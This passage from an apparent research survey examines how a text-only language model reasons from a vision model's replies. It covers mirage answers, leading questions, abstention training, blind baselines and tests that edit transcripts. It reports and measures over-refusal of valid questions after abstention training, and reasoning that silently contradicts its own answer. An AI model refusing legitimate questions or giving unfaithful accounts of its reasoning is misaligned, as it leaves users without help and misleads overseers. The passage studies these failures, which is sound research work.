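An observer trained this way would very probably report a blank image, but it might still answer if the program sent a photograph of the shop next door. It would also refuse more questions that it should answer, though these refusals, unlike mirage answers, would be visible in the transcript. The false-refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs, which differed only in random seed. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirage answers to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of questions with valid images, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

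The automated judge behind these figures labeled too many responses as mirages. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage labels, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. The models they checked kept the same ranking under the human labels.

The training seems to work because of the wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues instead trained the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, the mirage rate stayed at 77.3%. Training only on valid images with correct answers raised it from 44.7% to 96.4%. Fine-tuning can make a vision model more accurate without making it rely more on the image. *ECG Mirage* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' outcomes from heart recordings, reports that a common fine-tuning method, LoRA, substantially improved the predictions, but that performance was similar whether the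 model received the patient's own recording, another patient's or none.

A separate program can also check for mirages without retraining. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a second image-and-text model to measure how well the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. The 14 models tested had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The check reduced the rate to 7.5% on its own, and to between 5.9% and 7.2% when combined with other checks. Ahmed and colleagues found that the strongest checks of this general type could match the mirage rate achieved by their training for one model, but kept fewer correct answers on valid images (38% to 40%, against 45%). Checking whether the image matches the question also wouldn't catch an observer that misreads the sign in the right photograph.

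### Questions that supply their own answer

The reasoner can also cause false replies by asking about something that isn't there. Suppose the bakery has no sign, only a menu taped inside the glass door. If the reasoner asks "Is there a sign on the door?", the observer can say no. But "What does the sign on the door say?" assumes there is a sign, and an observer that accepts this assumption may well reply "OPEN". The transcript then records a sign that the reasoner introduced without access to the image.

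Elizabeth Loftus studied this effect in human eyewitnesses in 1975. Questions that presupposed an object made people more likely to report later that they had seen it, even when it wasn't there. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for vision-language models, *PVFH-Bench*, from 258 photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that was in it and a similar-looking one that wasn't, such as a newspaper and a magazine.

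Ten models confirmed the real object 97.4% of the time on average. When asked directly whether the lookalike was there, they correctly said no 77.8% of the time. But when the question assumed the lookalike was there, for example by asking whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the picture, they rejected the premise only 43.5% of the time. They rejected it 72.8% of the time when the absent object was not a lookalike. So the false premise and the resemblance each lower accuracy, and together they lower it much more.

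Reasoning before replying lowered the average accuracy of the five models that had a reasoning mode from 60.9% to 40.2% on the leading questions. More than two-thirds of the errors in this mode involved objects that the same model had correctly said were absent when asked directly. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus worked out that a picture contained no licence plate, considered which nearby sign the user might have meant, and answered that the licence plate was to the right of the street sign. A reasoner that received only this reply would have no indication that the observer had found no plate.

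Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, tested what happens when a false premise persists through a conversation. Each dialogue asked three questions that described an object correctly, then seven that repeated one false description. On average, the 20 models corrected the description about 56% of the time when it named the wrong thing, such as a bus instead of a train, 41% when it got a property such as colour wrong, and 15% when it got the location wrong. A small follow-up showed that these rates depend partly on the wording. Half of the models were noticeably less likely to correct the premise at the last false question than at the first.

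Ma and colleagues caution that going along with a false description isn't always an error. In one example, the user calls a train the "bus on the tracks", and GPT-5.4 replies that it appears to be at a station platform. This reply doesn't mislead a user who can see the train. In the two-model design, however, the language model asking the questions can't see the picture, so it would take the reply as confirmation that there is a bus and might base its next question on that.

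ChatCaptioner probably encouraged leading questions by instructing ChatGPT to avoid yes/no questions, which usually yield less information. The instruction reduced the share of yes/no questions from 33% to 2%, but it also discouraged questions that check whether an object is present, such as "Is there a sign?" ChatGPT instead asked questions that assumed the object was there, such as what colour the woman's glasses were and where on the dock the "No Swimming Allowed" sign stood. If BLIP-2 had invented the glasses in an earlier reply, the question about their colour would present them to it as fact.

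### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to let the vision model answer "don't know". Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to this effect to ChatCaptioner. In one example, BLIP-2 had guessed that an unrecognisable shop was a petrol station, but with the instruction it replied "Not sure". To test whether such replies were justified, the researchers collected 1,800 questions about 200 images and examined the 147 on which BLIP-2 expressed uncertainty. People judged 88 of these (60%) to be unanswerable from the image. BLIP-2 would have answered another 30 (20%) wrongly and the remaining 29 correctly.

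BLIP-2's expressions of doubt were therefore usually warranted, but their absence was a much less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the instruction prevented only about 15% of its wrong answers. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, responded more strongly. Telling it to abstain when the image didn't support an answer lowered its mirage rate from 44.7% to 7.0%, but it then refused 38.0% of questions with valid images. Telling it to answer directly raised the mirage rate to 89.9%. Builders who ask a vision model for short, tidy replies may therefore be making those replies less reliable.

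Another remedy is to question the vision model more than once and compare its replies. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a model that mentions a potted plant in its caption and then answers "No" when asked whether there is a potted plant in the image. Such a contradiction is a useful sign of error. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. The diagnoses varied widely, which a single reply could not have shown. They propose that a controlling program compare a vision model's reply to a question with its replies when the question is rephrased and when the image is removed.

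Agreement between replies is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that one is wrong, because a vision model can repeat the same mistake. An example is the miscount of sculptures that VISTA's reasoner had to override. Rephrasing a question tests more than repeating it, since Ben-Levi and colleagues found that a paraphrase alone can switch a model between mirage-like and other responses. But the new question has to drop the old one's assumption that an object is present. If there is no magazine, asking where it is in five different ways may produce five consistent wrong answers. In PVFH-Bench, asking directly whether the object was there would have exposed more than two-thirds of the errors that models made in reasoning mode.

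*Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) builds this check into the conversation. Its system, CoQAH, paired GPT-4 with an observer trained on computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. The observer answered 99.7% of standard test questions correctly as long as they followed fixed templates, so GPT-4 had to assemble its questions from a list of permitted types, objects and relations. If GPT-4 asked for the colour of the small object to the right of the shiny red one, the program first asked the observer whether such an object existed and how many there were. It passed on the original question only if there was exactly one. Otherwise it told GPT-4 that there was no such object, or how many there were.

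On a sample of about 360 questions written by people, accuracy was 75.8% when GPT-4 had to use the templates and 35.6% when it could phrase its own questions freely. The check on existence and number added only 1.1 percentage points, or roughly four more correct answers. It may have increased the share of true replies by more than that, but Kim and colleagues measured only the final answers.

They also sorted the conversations that ended in a wrong answer by cause. In 48% of them, GPT-4 failed to ask a key question or drew a hasty conclusion. Wrong replies from the observer accounted for 25%, even though it was almost perfect on its standard test. Another 11% involved questions that no combination of templates could answer. In the bakery, templates might establish that there is a sign and one person inside, but if none covers what that person is doing, the reasoner can't learn that the baker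 is cleaning up after closing.

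## Whether the final answer depends on the transcript

The language model can answer from general knowledge without using the vision model's replies, even when those replies are true and are its only source of information about the image. A simple first check is to give it the question alone and measure how often it answers correctly.

### What a blind baseline leaves open

Huang and colleagues ran this check for *Be My Eyes*. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the text-only reasoner DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.8% from the text alone and 67.4% with the observer. On MathVista, a set of maths questions about charts and diagrams, the reasoner's score rose from 37.1% to 72.7% with the observer.

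It is tempting to subtract and conclude that the conversation made the difference for 12.6% of the MMMU questions. That is only the minimum. Let $b$ be the percentage of questions that are right without the conversation, $c$ the percentage right with it, and $g$ the percentage right with it and wrong without it. The questions that are right both times make up $c-g$, which can't exceed $b$. And $g$ can't exceed $100-b$, the percentage that the reasoner gets wrong on its own. So:

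$$
\max(0,\ c-b)\ \le\ g\ \le\ \min(c,\ 100-b)
$$

For MMMU, $g$ lies between 12.6 and 45.2 points of the 67.4. At the lower end, the conversation corrected some of the reasoner's wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. At the upper end, it corrected every wrong answer but changed 32.6 points' worth of right answers to wrong ones. The upper end is far-fetched, but the totals aren't enough to determine where in the range the true value lies.

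| Test | Reasoner, text only | Trained observer alone | Both together | Right only with the conversation (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 54.8 | 54.6 | 67.4 | 12.6 to 45.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.8 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 20.4 to 57.2 |
| MathVista | 37.1 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 35.6 to 62.9 |
| MathVision | 42.6 | 26.8 | 48.5 | 5.9 to 48.5 |

Even an exact value of $g$ wouldn't isolate the reasoner's use of the transcript, because the observer in this system has the image and gives the final answer. On MathVista, the trained observer alone scores only 5.0 points less than the pair, so much of the increase from 37.1% to 72.7% could come from questions the observer can answer alone. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, the reasoner does better without the picture than the observer does with it, so general knowledge and calculation may account for most of the pair's score.

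The one-turn version of *Be My Eyes*, in which the reasoner answers, allows a cleaner comparison of answers with and without the description. With GPT-4 as the reasoner, adding the description raised accuracy from 48.9% to 64.0% on MMMU and from 30.9% to 67.2% on MathVista, so it changed at least 36% of the MathVista answers. But the observer had the question when it wrote the description, so the reasoner may sometimes have copied an answer from the description.

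Counting question by question would give $g$ directly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) does this for single models by counting the questions that a model gets right with the image but wrong from language alone. Huang and colleagues published a question-by-question breakdown for MMMU-Pro, but it compares the pair with the observer alone and with GPT-4o given the image, and includes no blind run. For the large group of questions that the observer alone got wrong and the pair got right, they credit the reasoner with picking up visual information from the observer. GPT-4 might have got some of those questions right from the text alone.

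Blind scores also vary widely between tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49% to 60% of questions correctly when given only the question and answer options, and 57% to 94% with the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which asks for open answers about pictures and other media, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. The blind run shows why one attempt per question isn't enough. The model got 67 of the 522 tasks right at least once in three blind attempts, but only four every time. Most of the blind successes were lucky guesses, some with invented reasons, such as that an orchestra's director stood too far away for a musician to touch.

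A blind baseline can also understate how much a model relies on prior knowledge, because the image may prompt the model to use that knowledge. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tested models on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual count for 16.6% of the edited items without an image and 75.9% with it. Replacing the picture with a grey rectangle changed 94.6% of the model's answers, so they did depend on the picture, but the model was using it to recognise a pig, for example, and then giving the usual number of legs.

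A caption could have the same effect on a text-only reasoner. Without a transcript, the reasoner might answer that it can't tell whether the shop is open. With the caption "A small bakery with a glass door and a striped awning", it might answer "yes" because bakeries are usually open when people photograph them. The answer would then depend on the transcript, but not on the reply about the sign.

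### Four ways to interfere with a transcript

Finding out which lines of a transcript affect the final answer requires changing them and rerunning the reasoner. Here $f(q,T)$ is the final answer that a reasoner gives to question $q$ with transcript $T$. Four kinds of change are common.

The first is to cut the transcript short. The tester records the answer with the full transcript, keeps only the caption and the first $k$ exchanges, and asks for an answer straight away. Over $N$ questions, the rate of agreement is

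$$
\text{Agreement}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q_n,T_n^{(k)})=f(q_n,T_n)\big]
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If agreement is already close to 100% with the caption alone, the questions and replies seldom decided the answer.

In a corruption test, the tester replaces one reply with a false one, for example OPEN with CLOSED. Call the edited transcript $T^{*}$:

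$$
\text{Corruption}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q_n,T_n^{*})\neq f(q_n,T_n)\big]
$$

The tester can keep the later lines as they were, which isolates the effect of the one false reply, or let the conversation continue from that reply. Continuing includes the effect on the reasoner's next questions, but it also gives the observer, which still has the photograph, a chance to contradict the false reply.

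A third test swaps in a transcript from another image. The tester runs the same question on two photographs, $A$ and $B$, whose transcripts support different answers, and checks whether the answer changes with the transcript:

$$
\text{Swap}=\Pr\big[f(q,T_A)\neq f(q,T_B)\ \big|\ T_A \text{ and } T_B \text{ support different answers}\big]
$$

Ding and colleagues apply the same logic to single models, using boxes that the model draws around objects instead of transcripts. Because the question is the same both times, a bias toward "yes" can't explain a difference. The condition after the bar matters because giving the same answer for two open shops is not an error.

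Finally, the tester can plant a bias in the main question, such as "I think the shop is closed, but I'd like to hear your view." If the suggestion is always wrong, the accuracy it costs is

$$
\text{Loss}=\text{Accuracy}(\text{plain question})-\text{Accuracy}(\text{question with suggestion})
$$

In the strict design, the suggestion could change which questions the reasoner asks or how it interprets the replies. Rerunning only the last step, with the biased question and the original transcript, would isolate the second effect, because any change in the answer would have to come from something outside the transcript.

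A hypothetical corruption test uses 100 photographs of open shops. In each transcript, the sign reads OPEN, the lights are on and someone is inside, and the reasoner answers "yes" every time. The tester then reverses one or more replies and reruns only the last step.

| Edit (invented numbers) | Answers that change, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None, simply rerun | 4 |
| Sign reads CLOSED | 22 |
| Lights are off | 9 |
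| Nobody is inside | 10 |
| All three replies reversed | 81 |

The first row is a control, because a reasoner that samples its words at random will sometimes change its answer even without an edit. After subtracting the control's changes, editing the sign reply accounts for 18 changed answers and editing all three replies accounts for 77. The edit is the only systematic difference between the runs, so these changes show that the reasoner used the replies.

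An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. When only the sign reply was reversed, 78 answers stayed the same. The reasoner may have mostly ignored the sign, but the last row suggests another explanation. The transcript still said that the lights were on and a person was at the counter, so the reasoner could have considered the sign and still found more support for "yes". The 19 answers that stayed "yes" after all three reversals may rest on the caption or on prior knowledge, and a run without the caption would help distinguish between the two.

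### What text-only models have shown

The nearest precedent, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), does not involve images. It compares three ways for a language model to reason before answering. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it wrote sub-questions, answered each one in a separate context without the main question, and then read the collected answers to reach a conclusion. For example, if asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it would look up the two dates separately and then compare them.

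The third method resembles IdealGPT or IMMO, except that the language model's own memory replaces the observer. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and covered a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
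| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to bias, in points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

The truncation score is the area between the agreement curve and the 100% line, so it is not a percentage of answers. For the corruption test, the model itself put a mistake into one step and then regenerated everything after it. The bias figure averages two tests. In one, every worked example in the prompt had the answer "A", which made little difference to any of the methods. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought and by 9.2 points with separate contexts.

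The middle column shows that the two effects had different causes. Most of the rise in corruption sensitivity came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers, even in one context. The protection against bias came only with separate contexts, and without them the question-and-answer format did worse than a chain of thought. This is a reason for a two-model system to withhold the main question from the observer, as IMMO and VISTA do. Withholding the question can't protect the last step, where the reasoner reads the user's suggestion along with the replies.

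The comparison with a reasoner and observer isn't exact. A model that has learned when The Shins formed can ignore a false date in its notes, but a text-only reasoner has no stored information about a particular bakery on a particular day. The final answer therefore probably depends more on the replies in the visual case, at least for questions with low blind scores. There is less reason to expect this for school science questions about food webs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct access to the model's actual reasoning, so all of these scores are indirect evidence of faithfulness.

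Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, extended the approach to twelve open reasoning models and 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. Each model first answered normally, producing output $o$. Then they inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of its reasoning and let it continue, producing output $o'$. They count the model as faithful on a problem if

$$
\chi(o)=1\quad\text{and}\quad\chi(o')=1\quad\text{and}\quad\kappa(o,o')=1
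$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion throughout, or if the text explains any change of conclusion. $\kappa$ is 1 if the inserted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3-32B to 26.1% for Magistral-Small, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict its share.

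Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. A model would continue from an argument for one answer and then give another without saying what was wrong with the first. Han and colleagues call some of these "silent corrections". Similarly, a reasoner given a transcript that reads OPEN could answer "no" without explanation, perhaps correctly. VISTA's reasoner overrode the count of people after asking about sculptures, but it at least left the conflicting replies in its log.

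*RFEval* requires the planted argument to favour a different answer from the one the model gave by itself, and any test on transcripts should do the same. If a reasoner already thinks the shop is closed, changing OPEN to CLOSED tests nothing. However, the definition is stricter than it needs to be. Read literally, it also fails a model that points out the planted flaw and keeps its original conclusion, because $\kappa$ is then zero, although this would be good behaviour for a reasoner that receives a doubtful reply.

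### What exists for systems with images

No published study appears to have edited the transcripts of a reasoner and observer pair and measured how often the final answer changed. Nguyen and colleagues came closest when they replayed VisualNoiseQA conversations step by step. This is nearly a truncation test, but they used the results to study confidence.

Ye and colleagues changed the vision model instead of the transcript. After training the VISTA reasoner with Qwen2.5-VL, they paired it with Gemma3. Accuracy on everyday scenes fell from 76.40% to 64.39%. Since the reasoner was the same, the new replies must have turned at least 12% of the answers from right to wrong, apart from random variation. On MMVP, a test of basic visual details, accuracy hardly changed (50.00% and 50.67%). As with the blind baselines, that could mean that few answers changed or that many changed in both directions.

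Annotators also traced 100 of VISTA's wrong answers to a cause. They attributed 56% to the sensor, which had misperceived something or refused a proper question, and 28% to the reasoner, for faults that included guessing. So in some cases the reasoner guessed even after the conversation. However, the annotators based these judgments on the logs, and nobody reran the conversations with the suspect lines corrected.

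A reply can also be replaced with a better one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, a different team from the one behind IMMO, took questions that a vision-language model had answered wrongly and gave it a description of the image by a stronger model that hadn't seen the question. They report the share of errors that this corrects:

$$
\text{Perceptual headroom}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected by the better description}}{\text{all wrong answers}}
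$$

They also did the reverse, giving the weaker model's own description to a stronger reasoner. On MathVista, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models they tested. Some of the corrections are probably luck, since an error counts as corrected if any one of several attempts succeeds. The experiment used a single description rather than a conversation, but the same substitution would work on one reply in a transcript.

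Other researchers have given false text to models that can also see the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that when such models receive a wrong caption and answer incorrectly, they have usually accepted the caption as true. Roughly 10% to 15% of outputs were correct but unfaithful. Some of the correct answers gave a new description of the picture without mentioning the caption. *ToolGate* (2026) made an agent that could see the image answer before and after each tool call. Most calls did not change the answer. When the answer was right before the call but the tool's output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) similarly replaces the image crop the model requested with a random one.

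Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. They put one false statement, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They tested ten open models on 3,000 questions and, for each model, counted only the questions it got right both without an inserted statement and with a true one. After the false statement, the model could give the right answer (recovery), the answer that the false statement implied (adoption), or something else.

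On photographs of everyday scenes, the models recovered 49.8% of the time and adopted the false statement 46.0% of the time. A neutral sentence in the same position left 94.3% of answers correct, so the errors came from the false statement rather than the interruption. The models recovered no more often (47.5%) on questions they had originally answered with more than 99% probability. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description containing the true fact, recovery rose to 86%, though one model, Qwen3.6-35B, did slightly worse with text.

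A model that has the image and adopts the false statement has failed to check it, but a text-only reasoner should follow a false reply unless something else in the transcript contradicts it. The 86% figure suggests that language models are fairly good at noticing such contradictions when both statements are in text. If that carries over to transcripts, changing a single reply will often leave the answer unchanged because the reasoner used the other lines. A test on a pair would therefore have to change every line that bears on the same fact, as in the last row of the invented example.

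### IMMO's second turn and its four cases

IMMO's turn experiment is a rough version of the truncation test. Accuracy rose up to the second turn, but on average the third, fourth and fifth did not improve it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ScienceQA requiring background knowledge more than many steps of reasoning. They add that the trained reasoner mostly learned to ask for a key fact and then to confirm it or ask about a side issue. If they are right, the later exchanges are largely redundant, and not every line of a five-turn transcript is a reason for the answer.

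The experiment can't show how many individual answers depended on the first two exchanges, because it compares total accuracy, where answers that improved may offset answers that got worse. Even the zero-turn setting includes the caption, and Yang and colleagues report no run without one. More than half of the questions have no image, so their correct answers can't depend on anything the observer sees.

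Three of the paper's four example conversations end in right answers, and the fourth is the one in which the observer misread the map as Nauru. The paper notes that in two of the three successes, the first reply already contained enough to answer the question. One of these is the food-web example, where the reasoner was right despite a wrong second reply. The paper does not discuss the third success.

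In the food-web example, the reasoner may have relied on the first reply and discounted the second. It may instead have used facts learned in training about which animal eats which, or guessed. Three reruns would take little compute and help distinguish these possibilities: one with no transcript, one with only the first exchange, and one with the first reply removed and the wrong second reply left in. If the answer stayed right in all three, the conversation was probably unnecessary. If it was right only when the first reply was present, the answer depended on that reply, and the reasoner could fairly be said to have compensated for the second.

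### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

Before anyone could edit a model's reasoning, researchers used a simpler method to look for signs that its answers didn't rely on the visual facts they seemed to need: they asked about those facts separately. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020), Selvaraju and colleagues paired questions that require reasoning with simpler perceptual sub-questions. A model that answers "yes, the shop is open" and then reports that the sign on the door reads CLOSED has probably not based its first answer on the sign. VISTA's list of permitted questions comes from this work.

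Later models show the same inconsistency. *Do You See Me* (2025) asked several models a perception question and a reasoning question about each image, and found repeated cases where a model answered the reasoning question correctly but the perception question incorrectly. Among responses with correct final answers, 29.0% contained a visual error in the written reasoning. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also describes models that reach correct answers through steps that don't match the image.

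Ding and colleagues measured perception by asking the model to draw a box around the relevant object. On a test of small objects in large pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 59.2% of questions correctly at a low image resolution, but its boxes were wrong for well over half of those correct answers. A model may see an object well enough to name its colour and still place the box badly, so the wrong boxes don't prove that it was guessing. Sub-questions are also inconclusive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which traces such consistency checks back to 2019, points out that they show when two answers disagree but not which one is wrong.

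In a reasoner and observer pair, the transcript already contains the sub-questions, so someone with the photographs could check the replies and compare how often the final answer is correct when they are true and when they are false. A large gap would be consistent with the reasoner using the replies, but wouldn't prove it, because a clear, typical photograph makes the replies more likely to be true and the answer easier to guess. Editing the replies for the same photograph avoids this problem.

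Some evidence suggests that answers follow observations more closely once the observations are written down. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* trained a model to count coloured blocks, but the model's direct answers often disagreed with its own counts. When the model received those counts as text and they were correct, it almost always derived the right answer. In Ding and colleagues' pictures of altered animals and objects, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers followed its boxes in 10.9% of image pairs when it answered directly, and in 60.9% when its prompt gave the boxes before the question.

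The same dependence made false observations more harmful. Ding and colleagues also used photographs from which an editor had removed an object, and in some of them the model still drew a box where the object had been. When asked directly whether the object was there, the model answered correctly for 46.7% of these photographs. It answered incorrectly for all of these photographs when the prompt included its own mistaken boxes.

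## What words leave out of the record

An observer describing a photograph in a few sentences has to choose what to include. It could in principle write out the whole picture as text, since a photograph file is a string of numbers, but a language model would understand little from millions of pixel values. Suppose the bakery's window holds a tray of 24 rolls, some seeded and some plain. Listing each roll in order as "seeded" or "plain" would take 24 words and preserve the pattern, which the five-word description "a tray of assorted rolls" leaves out.

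A fact can be missing from a transcript because it is hard to put into words, because the vision model failed to perceive it, or because the language model didn't ask about it. Researchers often attribute a wrong answer to the first cause without ruling out the other two.

### Which facts survive

A transcript can reproduce the writing on a sign well because that writing is already text. Exact positions are much harder to convey, because a phrase like "on the wall, just left of the hinge" describes thousands of pixels. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected 3,807 questions in *BLINK* about such things as which of two marked points is closer to the camera, which surface is darker once shading is discounted, and which point in a second photograph matches a point in the first. They argue that these tasks "resist mediation through natural language", partly because a spot is hard to pinpoint in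 words.

*BLINK* tested whether captions could replace images. GPT-4V wrote detailed captions, including the positions of the markers, and a text-only model answered the questions from them. The project page reports that this worked better on two popular tests, MMBench and MMMU, than on BLINK. But even with the images, GPT-4V answered only 51.26% of BLINK's questions correctly, compared with 95.70% for people. If a model can't judge depth, its captions won't convey depth either, so the result doesn't show that putting the images into words caused the lower scores on BLINK.

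Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured the loss of more ordinary facts in captions. They wrote about 50 multiple-choice questions for each of 657 images and removed the questions a text-only model could answer without a caption. GPT-5 answered close to 98% correctly from the images. When a text-only model answered from GPT-5's captions, accuracy was about 9 points lower. The drop was 5.0 points for product pages, 6.7 for documents, 11.3 for everyday photographs and 13.8 for scenes in which a robot might have to act. Some of the drop may come from the text-only model misreading good captions.

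Lengthening captions from 21 words to 317 raised accuracy by 33.8 points on average, but lengthening them from 317 to 471 added only 0.35. Giving the captioning models a list of topics to cover made the captions less useful, because the models tended to fill in the list like a form.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, came closest to separating the limits of text from the limits of the observer. They put 720 questions about 240 flowcharts to Qwen3.5-122B. The model answered from the picture, from text it had extracted from the picture without knowing the question, and from text derived from the chart's source data.

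| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Picture | 27.2% to 28.8% |
| Text extracted from the picture | 22.8% |
| Text from the source data | 87.1% |

Text could convey a flowchart's layout well enough for the model to reason from it, but the model couldn't extract that layout from the picture. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the source data included labels that the pictures often didn't show. But the gap was just as wide on questions about which boxes come directly after a given box (94.6% from the text against 23.5% from the picture). It also grew with the number of boxes, from 38.8 points for charts with at most ten to 85.2 points for charts with 21 to 40.

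When Zhang and colleagues edited the source text to change one arrow that mattered to the question, the model almost never gave the original answer. Changing an irrelevant arrow made little difference. A description that is almost entirely right can therefore still be useless for a particular question.

### Details that the reasoner has no reason to ask about

Follow-up questions are supposed to fill such gaps, but the reasoner first has to detect them. Suppose a small card in the corner of the bakery's window reads "Closed today for a family wedding", but the sign on the door still says OPEN. The observer could read the card if asked, but the reasoner asks only about the sign, the lights and the person inside. The observer's replies are all true, and the reasoner still wrongly concludes that the bakery is open.

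If the reasoner assigns such a card a 1% probability, then by its own estimate a question about cards has at most a 1% chance of changing the answer, while a question about the lights may have a 20% chance. With only two or three turns, it makes sense to ask about the lights instead. A general question such as "Is there anything else in the window?" might help, but the observer would still have to pick out the card as worth mentioning. In IMMO and VISTA, the observer isn't told that the user's question is whether the shop is open.

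*Read Before You Use* (2026) measured this kind of loss by replacing the images in 245 stored memories with captions. All 245 memories had originally contained enough information to answer the question. After the replacement, 60.8% still did with GPT-4o-mini's captions and 67.3% with Qwen3-VL-4B's. One caption described a whiteboard but left out that some of its dates were crossed out. A reasoner given this caption might ask what the dates were, but would probably not ask whether any were crossed out.

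Models can also miss a cue when they have both the image and the question. *Position* (2026) examined ten cluttered pictures with few useful cues and reported an "Active Discovery Failure", in which a model describes the clutter in detail but never mentions the information it needs. Ten pictures are too few to show how common this is, but missed questions and hasty conclusions were also the main cause of CoQAH's wrong answers.

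A single vision-language model has an advantage here because, as *VRIQ* (2026) points out, it may use a detail in its answer that it leaves out of its description. It could correctly answer "closed" because of the card while describing only the sign and the awning, though its explanation would then be incomplete. Under a text bottleneck, a card missing from the transcript can't affect the answer, so the two-model system would be wrong even though its transcript contains all the information about the image that its reasoner received.

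### How much accuracy the text channel costs

Yang and colleagues, who built IMMO, also tested it on SNLI-VE, in which a system decides whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. IMMO scored 65.7%, while OFA, a single model trained end to end, scored 91.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that for tasks like this "natural language is not enough to describe necessary visual information".

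The gap between IMMO and OFA can't be due only to IMMO using words where OFA uses vectors. LLaVA also passes visual information to its language model as vectors, and it scored only 40.3% without training on the task. Moreover, the test's statements come from an older text-only dataset whose writers worked from captions of the photographs and never saw the pictures, so a good caption was enough to determine the original answers. BLIP-2's captions and replies may have been worse than the human ones.

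*Be My Eyes* allows a better comparison because its GPT-4 reasoner is GPT-4o restricted to text, and Huang and colleagues also report GPT-4o's scores with the images. In the one-turn version, GPT-4 answers from a single description written by a much smaller observer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | From the description | From the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 64.0% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
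| MMMU-Pro | 48.3% | 56.7% | −8.4 |
| MathVista | 67.2% | 65.6% | +1.6 |
| MathVision | 31.0% | 36.4% | −5.4 |

On three of the four tests, GPT-4 scored modestly lower with the description than GPT-4o did with the image, and part of the gap comes from the observer's weaker vision. On MathVista, GPT-4 scored slightly higher.

In the MMMU-Pro breakdown by Huang and colleagues, the fourth-largest group is questions that GPT-4o got right with the image but the two-model system got wrong. They say these failures often come from "perception or communication errors", which leaves open how many arose because the vision model misread the image and how many because of its wording.

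They met the same problem when they made training data for the observer. GPT-4o played both roles in up to eight conversations per question, and they discarded the question if none reached the right answer. They say this typically happened because the visual information was too complex or abstract to convey in text. Some of these questions may have had a wrong reference answer, since the reference was GPT-4o's own answer from the image. The filter still removed many of the pictures that are hardest to describe, so the observer got little practice on them.

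*Perception or Reasoning?* provides the best evidence that putting an image into words reduces accuracy very little. Four vision-language models answered questions from the image and then from their own descriptions of it, written before they had the question. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions. Because each model wrote its own description, anything it had failed to perceive was missing both times, so the difference comes close to isolating the loss from using words. The loss in *CaptionQA* is larger, probably because it has 50 questions per image, more than one description can anticipate. Using a text bottleneck for its readable record may therefore reduce accuracy very little on some tasks and a lot on others.

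### Hidden states instead of sentences

*Latent-Lens*, by Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (October 2026), replaces the observer's sentences with its hidden states, the activations at each of its layers. The observer, SmolVLM-256M, first processes the image and the question. The program takes the hidden states at the last position of the input and averages them over the early, middle and late thirds of the observer's 30 layers:

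$$
v_b=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\ell\,\in\,\text{band } b} h_\ell,\qquad b=1,2,3
$$

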